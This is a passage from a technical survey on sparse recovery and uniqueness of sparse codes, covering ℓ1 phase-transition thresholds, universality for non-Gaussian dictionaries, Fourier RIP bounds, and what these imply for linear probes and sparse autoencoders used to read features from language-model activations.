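The cross-polytope in four dimensions has 24 edges, one for each choice of two atoms and their signs. The kernel of the four-atom dictionary consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1, −√3), so the condition above fails for the six edges that join a coordinate atom to the diagonal atom with opposite signs. The dictionary maps the cross-polytope to a three-dimensional solid with eight vertices and the other 18 edges. ℓ1 minimisation therefore recovers two-atom codes for 18 of the 24 combinations of support and signs, or 75%.

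Donoho and Tanner (2009) state in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* that, for any fixed dictionary with atoms in general position, the share of faces that survive equals the share of k-sparse problems that ℓ1 minimisation solves. For codes known to be non-negative, a simplex replaces the cross-polytope. The simplex has only one face for each support because there are no signs to choose.

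### Weak and strong thresholds

Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting Faces of Randomly-Projected Polytopes When the Projection Radically Lowers Dimension*, ask how many faces survive a Gaussian dictionary when k, d and m grow in fixed proportion. Below the weak threshold for k/d, the share of lost faces tends to zero, so the typical face survives. Below the strong threshold, the expected number of lost faces tends to zero, so with probability tending to one every face survives. With twice as many atoms as dimensions, the values of k/d are:

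| Codes | Weak threshold: typical face survives | Strong threshold: all faces survive |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0.3848 | 0.0894 |
| Non-negative | 0.5581 | 0.1335 |

Even when the share of lost faces is negligible, their number can be enormous. With d = 1,000, m = 2,000 and k = 200, a signed code lies between the two thresholds, and the cross-polytope has about 10^341 faces of the relevant size. If one in 10^300 of them were lost, ℓ1 minimisation would fail for about 10^41 combinations of support and signs, but random sampling would almost certainly never find one.

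As d/m falls to zero, the weak threshold approaches 1/(2 log(m/d)) for both signed and non-negative codes. The strong threshold approaches 1/(2e log(m/(d√π))) for signed codes and 1/(2e log(m/(2d√π))) for non-negative ones. The ratio of weak to strong therefore tends to e, about 2.72, but the convergence is slow, and at d/m = 1/2 the ratio for signed codes is still 4.3. In this limit, requiring all faces to survive lowers the threshold for k by only a constant factor, because the probability of losing any given face falls exponentially as k drops below the weak threshold. At the strong threshold, that probability is small enough to offset the number of faces.

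"Typical" is defined here by a particular probability distribution. Donoho and Tanner use the uniform distribution on the faces, so every support of size k is equally likely, and the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. In the terms of the first section, the weak threshold is a typical-support guarantee that holds for any magnitudes of the nonzero entries.

Transmission errors illustrate the difference between the strong and weak thresholds. A sender encodes a message so that the receiver can compute x = Dz, where z is the list of errors, and the receiver then looks for z by ℓ1 minimisation. Below the strong threshold, the receiver corrects every error even if an opponent who knows D and the message chooses which entries to corrupt and by how much. Below the weak threshold, the guarantee requires the positions and signs of the errors to be random and independent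 of D.

For a Gaussian dictionary, the support's independence from the dictionary matters more than its uniform distribution. Reordering the atoms or flipping their signs does not change the dictionary's distribution, so every face with k vertices is equally likely to survive. Restricting the supports to a list fixed before the dictionary is drawn therefore leaves the expected fraction of lost faces unchanged. But a shorter list contains fewer faces that could be lost, which affects the strong threshold. *Phase Transitions with Structured Sparsity* (2024) reports that, for signals with structured supports, the weak threshold stays the same while the strong one changes. If supports depend on the dictionary, for example because similar atoms tend to be active together, the average over faces no longer gives the success rate.

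Stojnic treats the weak threshold as exact and the known strong thresholds as lower bounds. Recovery of all codes is safe at 0.0894, but the true limit could be higher, because a few dictionaries that lose very many faces can make the expected number of lost faces large. Stojnic also defines a sectional threshold, between the weak and strong ones, for a fixed support and all sign patterns on it. He has only lower bounds for this threshold too.

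### Four limits for one dictionary

For d = 1,000 and m = 2,000, we can now compare four limits on how many atoms a code may have.

| What the guarantee covers | Largest k | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unique sparsest code, on any support, for almost all values | 999 | exact |
| Unique sparsest code, for every code | 500 | exact |
| ℓ1 minimisation finds the code, for most supports and signs | about 384 | asymptotic approximation |
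| ℓ1 minimisation finds the code, for every code | about 89 | asymptotic approximation |

The first two limits follow from the atoms being in general position. With probability one, any 1,000 atoms are linearly independent, so the spark is 1,001 and the condition k < spark/2 holds only up to k = 500.

The generic-value theorem of Lai and colleagues extends uniqueness to every k below d for almost all values, because each rival support can reproduce only a lower-dimensional set of values. The argument fails for supports of 1,000 atoms, because any 1,000 atoms span the whole space and can therefore produce every activation.

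The two ℓ1 figures are limiting thresholds multiplied by 1,000, so they are only approximate at this size. The figure of 384 is a good approximation. In the 2009 experiments, Donoho and Tanner found that the width of the transition from success to failure shrinks like 1/√m. Their measurements imply that for these dimensions the success rate drops from 90% to 10% over a range of about 36 atoms, centred within an atom or two of the predicted value. No comparable experiment can test the figure of 89, because it would have to find the worst face.

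When two guarantees concern the same kind of success, the uniform one, often called strong, allows fewer atoms than the typical one, often called weak. For uniqueness the limits are 500 atoms and 999, and for ℓ1 minimisation they are 89 and about 384. Across different kinds of success, the order can reverse, since the uniform guarantee of uniqueness allows more atoms than the typical guarantee for ℓ1 minimisation. A code with 450 atoms, for example, is always the unique sparsest code for its activation, but ℓ1 minimisation almost always returns a different one. Knowing that a guarantee is uniform is therefore little help in judging how many atoms it allows, unless we also know what it guarantees.

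### Does the dictionary have to be Gaussian?

Donoho and Tanner's proofs rely on a Gaussian matrix looking the same from every direction. In a 2009 paper, they tested whether the thresholds also hold for matrices without this property. They took eight kinds of non-Gaussian random matrix, including matrices with entries of 0 or 1, matrices with mostly zero entries, and random rows of Fourier-type and Hadamard matrices (Hadamard matrices have orthogonal rows made of 1s and −1s). They tested each kind with signed and with non-negative codes, drew supports at random, and counted a recovery as successful if it was correct to six digits. For each combination of k, d and m, they compared 200 non-Gaussian problems with 1,000 Gaussian ones. Most runs used dictionaries of 200, 400 or 1,600 atoms. They solved 2,948,000 optimisation problems, which took 6.8 years of processor time.

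The curves along which half of the recoveries succeed were almost indistinguishable from those predicted by the Gaussian theory. To detect smaller differences, Donoho and Tanner divided the difference in success rates in each comparison by its standard error. Most of these scores were between −2 and 2, as expected by chance, but their averages drifted with d/m, which rules out exact agreement at finite sizes. The drift shrank roughly like 1/√m, so the data are consistent with agreement in the limit as m grows.

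The largest discrepancies came from very sparse matrices with few rows. When 90% of the entries are zero and d is small, some sets of columns are dependent for trivial reasons, and ℓ1 minimisation fails more often. The effect faded as the matrices grew. Donoho and Tanner also note that universality has obvious exceptions, such as a matrix in which every entry is 1.

Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari (2012), in *Universality in polytope phase transitions and message passing algorithms*, later proved that the weak threshold holds for matrices with independent entries whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Their proof requires each entry to include a small Gaussian component, a requirement they regard as an artefact of the method. They give the threshold in closed form. At d/m = 1/2 it is 0.386, which for d = 1,000 is one or two atoms above the table's figure.

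Oymak and Tropp (2015), in *Universality laws for randomized dimension reduction, with applications*, removed the Gaussian component. They allow any independent entries with symmetric distributions, variance one and a bounded moment of some order above four, which includes coin flips and many heavy-tailed distributions. Their result concerns one code fixed in advance. The directions in which the sum of absolute values does not increase from that code form a cone, and ℓ1 minimisation succeeds exactly when the kernel of D meets this cone only at zero.

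Two subspaces in general position meet only at zero if their dimensions add up to at most m. A similar rule holds for a random kernel and a cone, once we have a suitable measure of the cone's size. This measure, the statistical dimension, is the expected squared length of a standard Gaussian vector after projection onto the cone. The kernel has dimension m − d, so recovery succeeds with high probability once d is slightly larger than the cone's statistical dimension, and fails with high probability once d is slightly smaller. For a k-sparse code, the statistical dimension is close to m·ψ(k/m), where

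ψ(r) = min over τ ≥ 0 of [ r(1 + τ²) + (1 − r)·√(2/π)·∫ from τ to ∞ of (u − τ)² e^(−u²/2) du ].

With m = 2,000 and k = 386, this gives almost exactly 1,000 dimensions, which agrees with the closed formula. To extend the result beyond Gaussian matrices, Oymak and Tropp replace the entries of D with Gaussian ones and show that the outcome barely changes. Some directions in the cone put most of their weight on a few columns, where a replacement could change the outcome a great deal. For these directions, Oymak and Tropp leave those columns unchanged and show that the columns do not affect the answer.

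Their theorem applies when k is a fixed fraction of m or only slightly smaller. They leave open how sparse a code can be before universality fails, and why universality also appears in matrices with dependent entries.

Dudeja, Sen and Lu (2022) give part of the answer for such matrices in *Spectral Universality of Regularized Linear Regression with Nearly Deterministic Sensing Matrices*. They start with a deterministic matrix and randomise only the sign of each column. If two matrices of this kind have the same limiting spectrum, bounded norms and sufficiently generic singular vectors, a standard iterative algorithm performs equally well on both, on average over the entries of the code. The real version of the spikes-and-sinusoids dictionary meets these conditions once its columns have random signs. In simulations with about two million atoms, the algorithm's errors on this dictionary matched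 its errors on a random orthogonal matrix with the same spectrum.

This theorem covers a fixed number of steps of the algorithm. It extends to the final solution only under a strong convexity condition, which an ℓ1 penalty does not meet when m > d, so it does not cover ℓ1 minimisation itself. Adding a small multiple of the squared length to the penalty satisfies the condition. The theorem also assumes that the code has independent, identically distributed entries that do not depend on D.

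None of these results establishes the thresholds for a dictionary learned from data. The experiments used random matrices and supports drawn independently of them, and the proofs concern either random matrices or the class that Dudeja and colleagues define. Their genericity condition does suggest what to measure in a learned dictionary. It requires every inner product between two different atoms to shrink at a rate close to 1/√m, and it places similar bounds on the powers of DᵀD. A family of dictionaries in which some pair of atoms has inner product 0.9 at every size fails this condition. The class also assumes random column signs. This assumption does not restrict the dictionary if the signs in a code are fair coin flips, because flipping the columns at random then changes nothing, but it does restrict the dictionary if the codes are non-negative.

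Universality of the weak threshold also does not determine which rare failures a dictionary has. Two dictionaries can have the same success rate to many decimal places even though one of them fails on a small set of codes that matters to us. For example, if two atoms in a dictionary of 2,000 are identical, no code that uses either of them is unique, but a random support of ten atoms includes at least one of the two only about 1% of the time.

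### When non-negativity alone makes a code unique

Every guarantee so far has either compared a code only with others that are at least as sparse, or used ℓ1 minimisation to choose among the codes. A non-negative code can be unique in a stronger sense, where no other non-negative code of any sparsity gives the same activation. Any method that returns a non-negative code for that activation then finds the right one, whatever it minimises.

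A non-negative code z with support S is unique in this sense exactly when the kernel contains no non-zero vector v with v_i ≥ 0 for every i outside S. If such a v exists, adding a small positive multiple of it to z gives a second non-negative code. Conversely, if there is another non-negative code z′, then z′ − z is such a vector.

In the four-atom dictionary, this criterion gives a different answer from sparsity. The code (2, 1, 0, 0) is the only non-negative code for its activation. The code (0, 0, 0, √3) is the unique sparsest code for its activation, but it is not the only non-negative one, because (1, 1, 1, 0) gives the same activation. No two two-atom codes with positive entries gave the same activation, but any code that uses the diagonal atom has denser non-negative alternatives, which replace part of that atom with the three coordinate vectors.

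Donoho and Tanner (2008), in *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications*, found the exact probability for a large class of random dictionaries. The kernel must be in general position, and flipping the sign of any coordinate must leave its distribution unchanged, as is the case for Gaussian dictionaries with mean zero. A code with k atoms then fails to be the only non-negative one with the same probability as

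at most m − d − 1 heads in m − k − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

The coin-tossing probability above comes from Wendel's theorem, which gives the probability that symmetric random points all lie in one half-space. The kernel has dimension m − d, so after a choice of basis, each of the m coordinates of a kernel vector is the inner product of a fixed vector β_i with the vector c of its m − d coefficients. Uniqueness fails if some non-zero c has a non-negative inner product with β_i for all m − k atoms outside the support, which means that these m − k vectors all lie in one half-space.

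The expected number of heads is about (m − k)/2. Setting this equal to m − d gives the threshold, k = 2d − m. With d = 1,000 and m = 1,500, a code with 400 atoms is the only non-negative one with probability 99.9%, and a code with 500 atoms is the only one with probability 50%. Increasing m to 2,000 lowers the threshold to zero. The probability of uniqueness is then 49% for a code with one atom, 13% for 50 atoms, and 1% for 100 atoms. ℓ1 minimisation with the non-negativity constraint still finds most codes with up to about 558 atoms, because it excludes alternatives with a larger sum.

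At m = 2,000, uniqueness can fail because the atoms may surround the origin. If some non-negative combination of atoms, with at least one positive weight, equals zero, we can add its weights to any code without changing the resulting vector, so no code is unique, not even the zero code. This is impossible only if all atoms lie strictly on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. By Wendel's theorem, 2,000 symmetric random atoms in 1,000 dimensions do so with probability exactly one half.

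Adding one row to the dictionary changes this. Donoho and Tanner take a Gaussian matrix with d − 1 rows and add a row of ones. The activation then determines the sum of the weights, so all non-negative codes for it have the same ℓ1 norm. If ℓ1 minimisation has a unique solution, that solution must therefore be the only non-negative code. This means the simplex thresholds apply to uniqueness itself: with d = 1,000 and m = 2,000, they are about 558 atoms for most supports and 133 for all of them. Non-negative codes can thus be unique with many more atoms when the dictionary's atoms share a common direction than when they average out to zero.

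A carefully chosen dictionary does better still. Donoho and Tanner build one from a constant row and the sines and cosines of the lowest frequencies, with d rows in all for odd d. Every non-negative code with up to (d − 1)/2 atoms is then the only non-negative code that gives its activation, however large m is. For d = 999 the limit is 499 atoms, and the guarantee is deterministic. However, it holds only for exact reconstruction. Adjacent columns of this dictionary form the kind of Fourier block that Barnett, and Shah and Urschel, found to be exponentially close to singular. Two non-negative codes can therefore give almost the same activation without sharing any atoms, if they use alternate atoms from a long run of neighbours.

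## A vector chosen before the dictionary is drawn

The exact thresholds for Gaussian dictionaries rely on detailed knowledge of how D is distributed. When the code comes first, much weaker assumptions about D are enough. Candès and Plan (2010), in *A Probabilistic and RIPless Theory of Compressed Sensing*, build the dictionary row by row. Each row a is an independent sample from some distribution over vectors with m entries, and D consists of d such rows divided by √d. They assume two properties:

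- Isotropy: E[aaᵀ] is the identity matrix, so each entry of a row has mean square one and the product of two different entries averages to zero.
- Incoherence: no entry has a squared size above B. (Candès and Plan write μ for this bound, but it is unrelated to the inner products between atoms.)

Their Theorem 1.1 concerns a k-sparse code z that is fixed but otherwise arbitrary. If

d ≥ C₀(1 + β) · B · k · log m,

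then z is the unique ℓ1 solution for its activation with probability at least 1 − 5/m − e^(−β), where C₀ is a constant that they do not compute. The support, signs and sizes of z can be anything, as long as they do not depend on the rows. Candès and Plan stress that they make no claim about one matrix that works for all codes.

For random rows of the Fourier matrix, scaled so that every entry has size one, B is 1, its smallest possible value. The activation then consists of d of the m Fourier coefficients of z. Gaussian rows have a few large entries, which raises B to about 6 log m and adds a logarithmic factor to the required d. At the other extreme, B = m when each row measures a single entry of z at a random position. All d rows then miss a given entry with probability about e^(−d/m), which falls to 1/m only when d reaches m log m.

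Combs show that the factor k log m is necessary for Fourier rows. If k divides m, the transform of a comb of k equally spaced spikes is non-zero at only one in every k frequencies. With probability about e^(−d/k), d random frequencies miss all the non-zero ones, and the activation is zero. Keeping that probability below 1/m requires d ≥ k log m.

### One certificate for one sign pattern

The proof constructs an approximate version of the dual certificate from the section on spikes and sinusoids. It adapts an argument that David Gross developed for low-rank matrices. Let S be the support of z. Four conditions together imply that z is the unique ℓ1 solution:

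1. The atoms in S are far from dependent, in the sense that the inverse of D_SᵀD_S has norm at most 2.
2. For each atom outside S, the squares of its inner products with the atoms in S sum to at most 1.
3. The certificate's inner products with the atoms in S form a vector within distance 1/4 of the sign vector of z.
4. Its inner products with all other atoms have absolute value at most 1/4.

To see why, take a non-zero kernel vector h and split it into h_S and the remaining part h_out. By conditions 3 and 4, adding h to z raises the sum of absolute values by at least ¾‖h_out‖₁ − ¼‖h_S‖₂. Since D maps h_S and −h_out to the same vector, conditions 1 and 2 give ‖h_S‖₂ ≤ 2‖h_out‖₁. The increase is therefore at least ¼‖h_out‖₁, which is positive because h_out = 0 would force h_S = 0, and h is non-zero.

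To build the certificate, Candès and Plan divide the rows into about ½ log₂ k + 2 batches. They start from zero, so the initial distance to the sign vector is √k. They use each batch to estimate the remaining error and add that estimate to the certificate. The first two batches each shrink the error by a factor of 2√(log m), and every later batch halves it, so the final error is below 1/4. Gross called this the golfing scheme because each stroke brings the ball closer to the hole.

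The error after one batch depends only on rows already used, so it is independent of the next batch. The proof therefore needs to bound the effect of random rows on only one fixed vector at a time, which is much easier than bounding it for all vectors on S. The first two batches need on the order of Bk log m rows each, and later ones need only about Bk.

The proof sums failure probabilities over the atoms outside S, not over supports, which introduces a factor of log m. For one support, Condition 1 fails with probability at most 2k · exp(−3d/(28Bk)), which is below 2/m once d ≥ (56/3)Bk log m. For a Gaussian dictionary, the corresponding probability was e^(−cd), small enough to sum over all supports. Here the exponent is smaller by a factor of k, so summing over all supports would require d of order k² log(m/k).

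A second theorem allows noise and codes that are only approximately sparse. It needs D to nearly preserve the lengths of codes supported on the fixed support and any r further atoms, for a small r. This "weak RIP" requires d of order B · max(k log m, r log⁵ m). The error bound is larger than the full RIP's by a factor of at most order log² m.

### How many Fourier samples cover every code

In 2010, the best result that Candès and Plan could cite for the RIP required order k log⁴ m random Fourier rows. Haviv and Regev reduced this to k log² k log m in *The Restricted Isometry Property of Subsampled Fourier Matrices* (2015). Burstein, Iosevich and Krause proved the current bound in *Fourier Ratio and Restricted Isometry via Entropic Descent* (2026). For d up to m/2, order k log(2k) log(2em/k) rows are enough.

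The table compares these for m = 2²⁰ (about a million) and k = 2¹⁰. It leaves out the constants, which differ between results, so only the broad trend is meaningful.

| Guarantee | Order of d | d/k without constants |
|---|---|---|
| One code fixed in advance | k log m | 14 |
| Every code, 2010 | k log⁴ m | 37,000 |
| Every code, 2015 | k log² k log m | 670 |
| Every code, 2026 | k log(2k) log(2em/k) | 66 |

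The new proof uses a procedure that goes through the rows, predicts roughly how large each measurement of a code will be, and records only its mistakes. Each mistake lowers a relative entropy that starts no higher than about log(2em/k), and mistakes about large measurements lower it more. The records are therefore short and few enough for a union bound, so the proof doesn't need a separate count for every support.

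The additional logarithm is unavoidable for Walsh matrices. An m × m Walsh matrix, where m = 2ⁿ, has rows and columns labeled by strings of n bits. An entry is −1 if its row and column strings are both 1 in an odd number of positions, and 1 otherwise. *An Improved Lower Bound for Sparse Reconstruction from Subsampled Hadamard Matrices* (Błasiok, Lopatto and colleagues, 2019) showed that if d is below a small multiple of k log k log(m/k), then d random rows almost surely have a nonzero k-sparse vector in their kernel. This holds when k and m/k both exceed a fixed power of log m.

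These kernel vectors come from subspaces. Take k strings that are closed under bitwise addition, and let a vector equal 1 on them and 0 elsewhere. Its Walsh transform is non-zero at only m/k rows, so a random selection misses all of them with probability about e^(−d/k). For m = 2²⁰, k = 2¹⁰ and an average of d = 50,000 selected rows, this probability is about 2 × 10^−22. But there are about 4 × 10³⁰ such subspaces, so on average about 800 million of these vectors lie in the kernel. A second-moment calculation like theirs gives at least an 89% chance that the kernel contains such a vector. Splitting the vector in half gives two codes with 512 atoms each and the same activation. Uniqueness itself therefore fails for some codes, although any particular vector of this kind, chosen in advance, is almost never in the kernel.

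For the ordinary Fourier matrix, it is unknown whether covering every code takes more rows than covering one. Combs are the natural counterpart of the subspaces, but there are far fewer of them. Changing the phases of a k-spike comb moves its transform among k disjoint sets of frequencies, and random rows must hit every set, which takes about k log k draws. Any matrix with the RIP also needs order k log(m/k) rows. Bandeira and colleagues, in their paper on discrete uncertainty principles, proved a lower bound of order k log m when k divides m. Błasiok and colleagues describe a widely held conjecture that order k log m rows are also enough. If it is true, the uniform guarantee for Fourier rows needs only a constant factor more rows than the fixed-vector one.

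An earlier paper had claimed that a Walsh-type lower bound extends to the Fourier matrix. Siegel (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Bounds on the Fourier Sampling Numbers of Besov Spaces*, found an error in the argument. The argument multiplies terms of the form 1 + χ, which are non-negative when χ is always 1 or −1 but complex for general Fourier modes. Siegel's corrected bound is weaker but applies to the Fourier transform on every finite abelian group and to any choice of rows, including a carefully designed one. With half the rows, it limits k to order m/(log m)^0.3.

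### Explicit constants for Gaussian atoms

None of these bounds gives a number of dimensions, because their constants are unknown. For Gaussian dictionaries, Ayaz and Rauhut proved an explicit condition. A fixed k-sparse code is the unique ℓ1 solution with probability at least 1 − ε if

d ≥ k · [√(2 ln(2m/ε)) + 1 + √(2 ln(2/ε)/k)]².

(The preprint has the 1 inside the first square root, but the proof gives this form.) The proof needs no batches because the atoms are independent. The atoms in the support determine a certificate, and its inner product with any other atom is a Gaussian variable with variance at most k/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the support atoms. A union bound over the atoms outside the support completes the proof.

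For m = 4,096, k = 40 and ε = 0.01, the condition requires 1,814 dimensions. The actual transition is near 246, based on the statistical dimension from the previous section, so the explicit bound is sufficient but much larger than necessary. When m and k are large and k/m is small, the condition approaches d ≥ 2k ln m, and the constant 2 is optimal.

For dictionaries with random entries of ±1, Ayaz and Rauhut obtain the same limit, but their explicit bound contains the denominator 1 − 5.45√(ln(4/ε)/ln(4m/ε)). With ε = 0.01, the denominator is positive only if m exceeds about 10⁷⁴, so the bound does not apply to any dictionary that could exist.

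### A failing code for almost every dictionary

Gaussian dictionaries can have a fixed-vector guarantee even though almost every draw fails on some code. For example, when d = 1,000 and m = 2,000, the strong threshold is about k = 89 and the weak threshold is about k = 384. At k = 300, between the two, ℓ1 minimisation almost certainly recovers a code chosen before the dictionary is drawn.

Now suppose we choose the code after seeing the dictionary. The first 1,001 atoms are linearly dependent, so there is a kernel vector v supported on them. It is unique up to scale, and for Gaussian atoms its direction is uniformly random. The 300 largest of its 1,001 entries in absolute value hold about 58% of its total absolute value, varying by less than one percentage point in most draws. Let z keep these 300 entries and set the rest to zero. The code z − v gives the same activation using the other 701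 atoms, and its sum of absolute values is smaller than that of z, in a ratio of about 42 to 58. ℓ1 minimisation therefore fails to recover z, even though z is the unique sparsest code for its activation.

This works for almost every draw of D, and finding z only requires solving one linear system. Someone who cannot see D has almost no chance of choosing such a code.

### From each code to most codes

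The fixed-vector form does imply a weaker result about a single dictionary. As the first section showed with Markov's inequality, if a random dictionary fails on each code with probability at most ε, then all but a √ε share of dictionaries fail on at most a √ε share of codes drawn independently of them. More generally, for every η > 0, the probability that the dictionary fails on more than an η share of these codes is at most ε/η.

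In Candès and Plan's theorem, the failure probability is close to 5/m if β is large. For m = 2²⁰ this is about 5 × 10^−6, so all but 0.22% of dictionaries fail on at most 0.22% of codes. For a list of 2,000 codes chosen before the dictionary D is drawn, a union bound gives a 99% chance that D works for all of them.

The set of good dictionaries depends on the distribution of the codes. A dictionary that works for 99.78% of codes under one distribution may do badly under another. If someone chooses the distribution after seeing D, the argument no longer applies, because the distribution could put all its weight on the failing code constructed above.

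### Reading features with linear probes

The same difference in quantifiers appears in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026), which separates two claims that researchers often treat as equivalent. Linear representation means that the model's activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, x = Dz. Linear accessibility means that each feature i has a linear probe, a fixed vector b_i such that the inner product ⟨b_i, x⟩ is within ε of z_i. Interpretability researchers often use such probes to read features from activations.

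They require this accuracy for every k-sparse code with entries between −1 and 1. On the order of k² log m dimensions are enough. If the probes are the atoms themselves, the error for feature i is the sum of z_j⟨a_i, a_j⟩ over the other active features j. An adversary can choose features whose contributions all have the same sign, so each inner product must be below about ε/k. Random atoms achieve this in on the order of (k/ε)² log m dimensions.

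They also proved that at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions are necessary, so no choice of atoms and probes does much better. The proof uses the matrix of all inner products between probes and atoms, which has rank at most d. A low-rank matrix with ones on the diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal, and this also applies to every large subset of the features. Turán's theorem on graphs then yields a feature whose probe responds to at least 2k others, and at least k of those responses have the same sign. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probes does not remove the quadratic growth in k. The lower bound requires m > 5k³/ε², which for k = 40 and ε = 0.5 means more than 1.28 million features.

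If the code is fixed before the atoms, the contributions tend to cancel. A sum of k independent terms of size 1/√d is typically about √(k/d), whereas the worst case grows like k/√d. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, uses this to reduce the requirement to order k log m. The atoms are independent and uniformly distributed on the unit sphere, the probes are the atoms, and the code must be independent of them. Without noise, Vompa's Lemma 1 guarantees errors below ε for all features at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

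d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ).

For m = 4,096, k = 40, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this gives 320 × 13.616, or 4,358 dimensions. The guarantee has no value here, because with only 4,096 dimensions the atoms could be orthogonal and the probes would make no error. A Gaussian approximation to the tail, which Vompa found accurate in simulations when failures were rare, lowers the requirement only to about 3,550. The guarantee is more useful for larger dictionaries, because the required dimension grows only logarithmically with the number of features. For a million features with the same k, ε and δ, the original formula gives about 6,100 dimensions.

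With 4,358 dimensions, a code chosen before the dictionary is drawn has at most a 1% chance of producing any error above 0.5, but this guarantee is far from uniform. Once the dictionary is known, an adversary can take any inactive feature, activate the 40 features whose atoms have the largest inner products with its atom, and give each coefficient the same sign as its inner product. In a random dictionary, the probe's output for the inactive feature is then about 1.8 instead of 0.

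These results concern read-out, which is much more demanding than uniqueness. For a Gaussian dictionary with 4,096 atoms and codes with 40, the requirements are:

| Goal | Codes covered | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Unique sparsest code | every code | 80 |
| Recovery by ℓ1 minimisation, actual transition | one fixed code | about 246 |
| Recovery by ℓ1 minimisation, explicit bound | one fixed code, 99% | 1,814 |
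| Linear read-out within 0.5, explicit bound | one fixed code, 99% | 4,358 |

A failure of linear read-out is therefore no evidence that a code has rivals. However, if linear read-out has an error below 1/2 for every k-sparse code, all of these codes are unique. Otherwise, two of them would share an activation, and we could scale their difference so that its largest entry is 1, then split its support into two halves of at most k atoms. This gives two k-sparse codes with the same activation whose values for one feature differ by 1, and no single reading can be less than 1/2 away from both values. This argument needs accurate readings for both codes, but Vompa's guarantee covers only the code chosen in advance, so a rival on which read-out fails may still exist.

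Most SAE encoders compute inner products once and apply a threshold, so they share the limits of linear probes. Vompa compared them with encoders that repeatedly subtract the part of the activation they have already reconstructed. These iterative encoders raised the explained variance from 0.70 to 0.76 on activations of the image model CLIP. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the explained variance stayed at 0.999, but an encoder based on matching pursuit, which picks one atom at a time, reduced the added prediction loss from 0.100 to 0.041. Vompa trained a separate dictionary with each encoder, so part of the improvement may come from better atoms.

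### A dictionary fitted to its activations

An SAE does not meet the independence condition of the fixed-vector theorems, because training fits the dictionary to the activations and the code then depends on both.

We cannot repair this by treating the activation as the fixed vector. Suppose x is a given non-zero activation, D is an independent Gaussian dictionary, and k < d. There are finitely many supports of size k, and the columns in each span a k-dimensional subspace that contains x with probability zero. So x almost surely has no exact k-sparse code. When an activation does have a sparse code, it is because the dictionary suits it, and the theorems exclude this dependence.

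Testing on held-out activations removes only part of the problem. These activations are independent of the training sample, but they come from the same model, so the same features tend to occur together in both. The features' directions may reflect this. Vompa mentions "Christmas" and "December" as features that can point in similar directions because they often appear together.

Even very small correlations matter. In 4,358 dimensions, two random atoms typically have an inner product of about 0.015 in absolute value. If 40 features are active with strength 1, the random signs mostly cancel, and the total interference on each feature is typically about 0.09. If the inner products among these 40 atoms instead average +0.013, the interference reaches 0.5. The guarantee would then fail for this combination of features, even though no single pair would look unusual. Vompa acknowledges that directions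 in real networks need not be uniformly distributed, as the theorem assumes.

Dependence between the code and the dictionary can also help recovery. An SAE trained with an ℓ1 penalty adjusts its dictionary so that the training activations have codes with small sums of absolute values, which may make ℓ1 minimisation more reliable on those activations than on random codes. At the other extreme, ℓ1 minimisation fails on the code built from a kernel vector. We cannot determine from the fixed-vector theorems where a trained dictionary falls between these two cases.

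The initial weights and the order of the data are random, so one could define a failure probability over repeated training runs. But each run produces its own atoms, so a code from one run has no fixed meaning in another. The Markov argument also starts from a bound ε on the failure probability, and none of these theorems provides one for the distribution over training runs.

A uniform guarantee would avoid the problem of dependence because it also covers codes that someone chooses after seeing the dictionary. Burstein and colleagues argue that recovery needs uniformity because a candidate reconstruction always depends on the measurements. Their theorem gives a uniform guarantee for most random selections of rows, but a trained dictionary is not a random selection of rows, so the guarantee would have to be proved for that particular matrix.

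## A fixed dictionary with randomly chosen supports

A trained dictionary is one particular matrix, so a guarantee for it must use quantities we can compute from it. Coherence, μ, is the easiest to compute, but the condition k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 allows few atoms in a decomposition, because μ cannot be small when the dictionary has many more atoms than dimensions.

### The square-root barrier

Bandeira and colleagues prove the lower bound on μ from the first section, known as the Welch bound, by averaging. The squares of all inner products between atoms, including each atom with itself, add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues of DDᵀ. There are d eigenvalues and their sum is m, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their squares add up to at least m²/d. Each atom contributes 1 through its inner product with itself, which leaves at least m²/d − m for the other m(m − 1) entries. The largest of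 these is at least as big as their average, so

μ² ≥ (m − d)/(d(m − 1)).

For d = 768 and m = 4,096, the right-hand side is 3,328/(768 × 4,095), or 0.001058. Taking the square root shows that the coherence is at least 0.0325, which makes (1 + 1/0.0325)/2 about 15.9. The coherence bound therefore can't guarantee uniqueness for more than 15 atoms in any dictionary of this shape, and for most dictionaries the limit is far lower. A Gaussian dictionary typically has a coherence of about 0.19, which guarantees uniqueness for up to three atoms.

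In every dimension d, the coherence is at least 1/√(2d − 1) whenever m ≥ 2d, so the guarantee covers at most about √(d/2) atoms. Covering 100 atoms requires almost 20,000 dimensions. Cleverer deterministic designs have barely raised this limit. Bandeira and colleagues know of only one unconditional construction with the RIP beyond order √d, and it reaches d^(1/2+ε) for a small ε.

Coherence guarantees uniqueness on somewhat larger supports if we exclude exceptional coefficient values. Any k atoms are linearly independent when (k − 1)μ < 1, which holds up to k = 31 at μ = 0.0325. No atom then lies in the span of 30 others, so on every support of up to 30 atoms, almost all coefficient values give a unique sparsest code.

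Beyond that point, other equally sparse codes may exist, but they must share atoms with the original. Tropp's *The Sparsity Gap* bounds how many. If 50 independent atoms from a dictionary with coherence μ = 0.0325 have generic values, any other 50-atom code for the same activation must reuse at least 48 of them. At μ = 0.1, the same bound guarantees only one shared atom.

### Most supports instead of all

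The condition (k − 1)μ < 1 allows for the worst case, in which the inner products among the chosen atoms are all as large as possible and add without cancelling. In *On the Conditioning of Random Subdictionaries*, Tropp keeps the dictionary fixed and draws the k atoms uniformly at random. Let S be the set of chosen atoms and D_S the matrix with those atoms as columns. The norm ‖D_SᵀD_S − I‖ is the smallest δ for which D preserves the squared length of every code supported on S within a factor of 1 ± δ.

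Tropp's simplest theorem concerns tight frames, which are dictionaries whose rows are orthogonal and equally long. For a tight frame with m ≥ 2d, the expected value of this norm is at most

C√(μ² k log(k + 1)),

provided that the bound is below 1. If μ is close to 1/√d, this allows k of order d/log d instead of √d.

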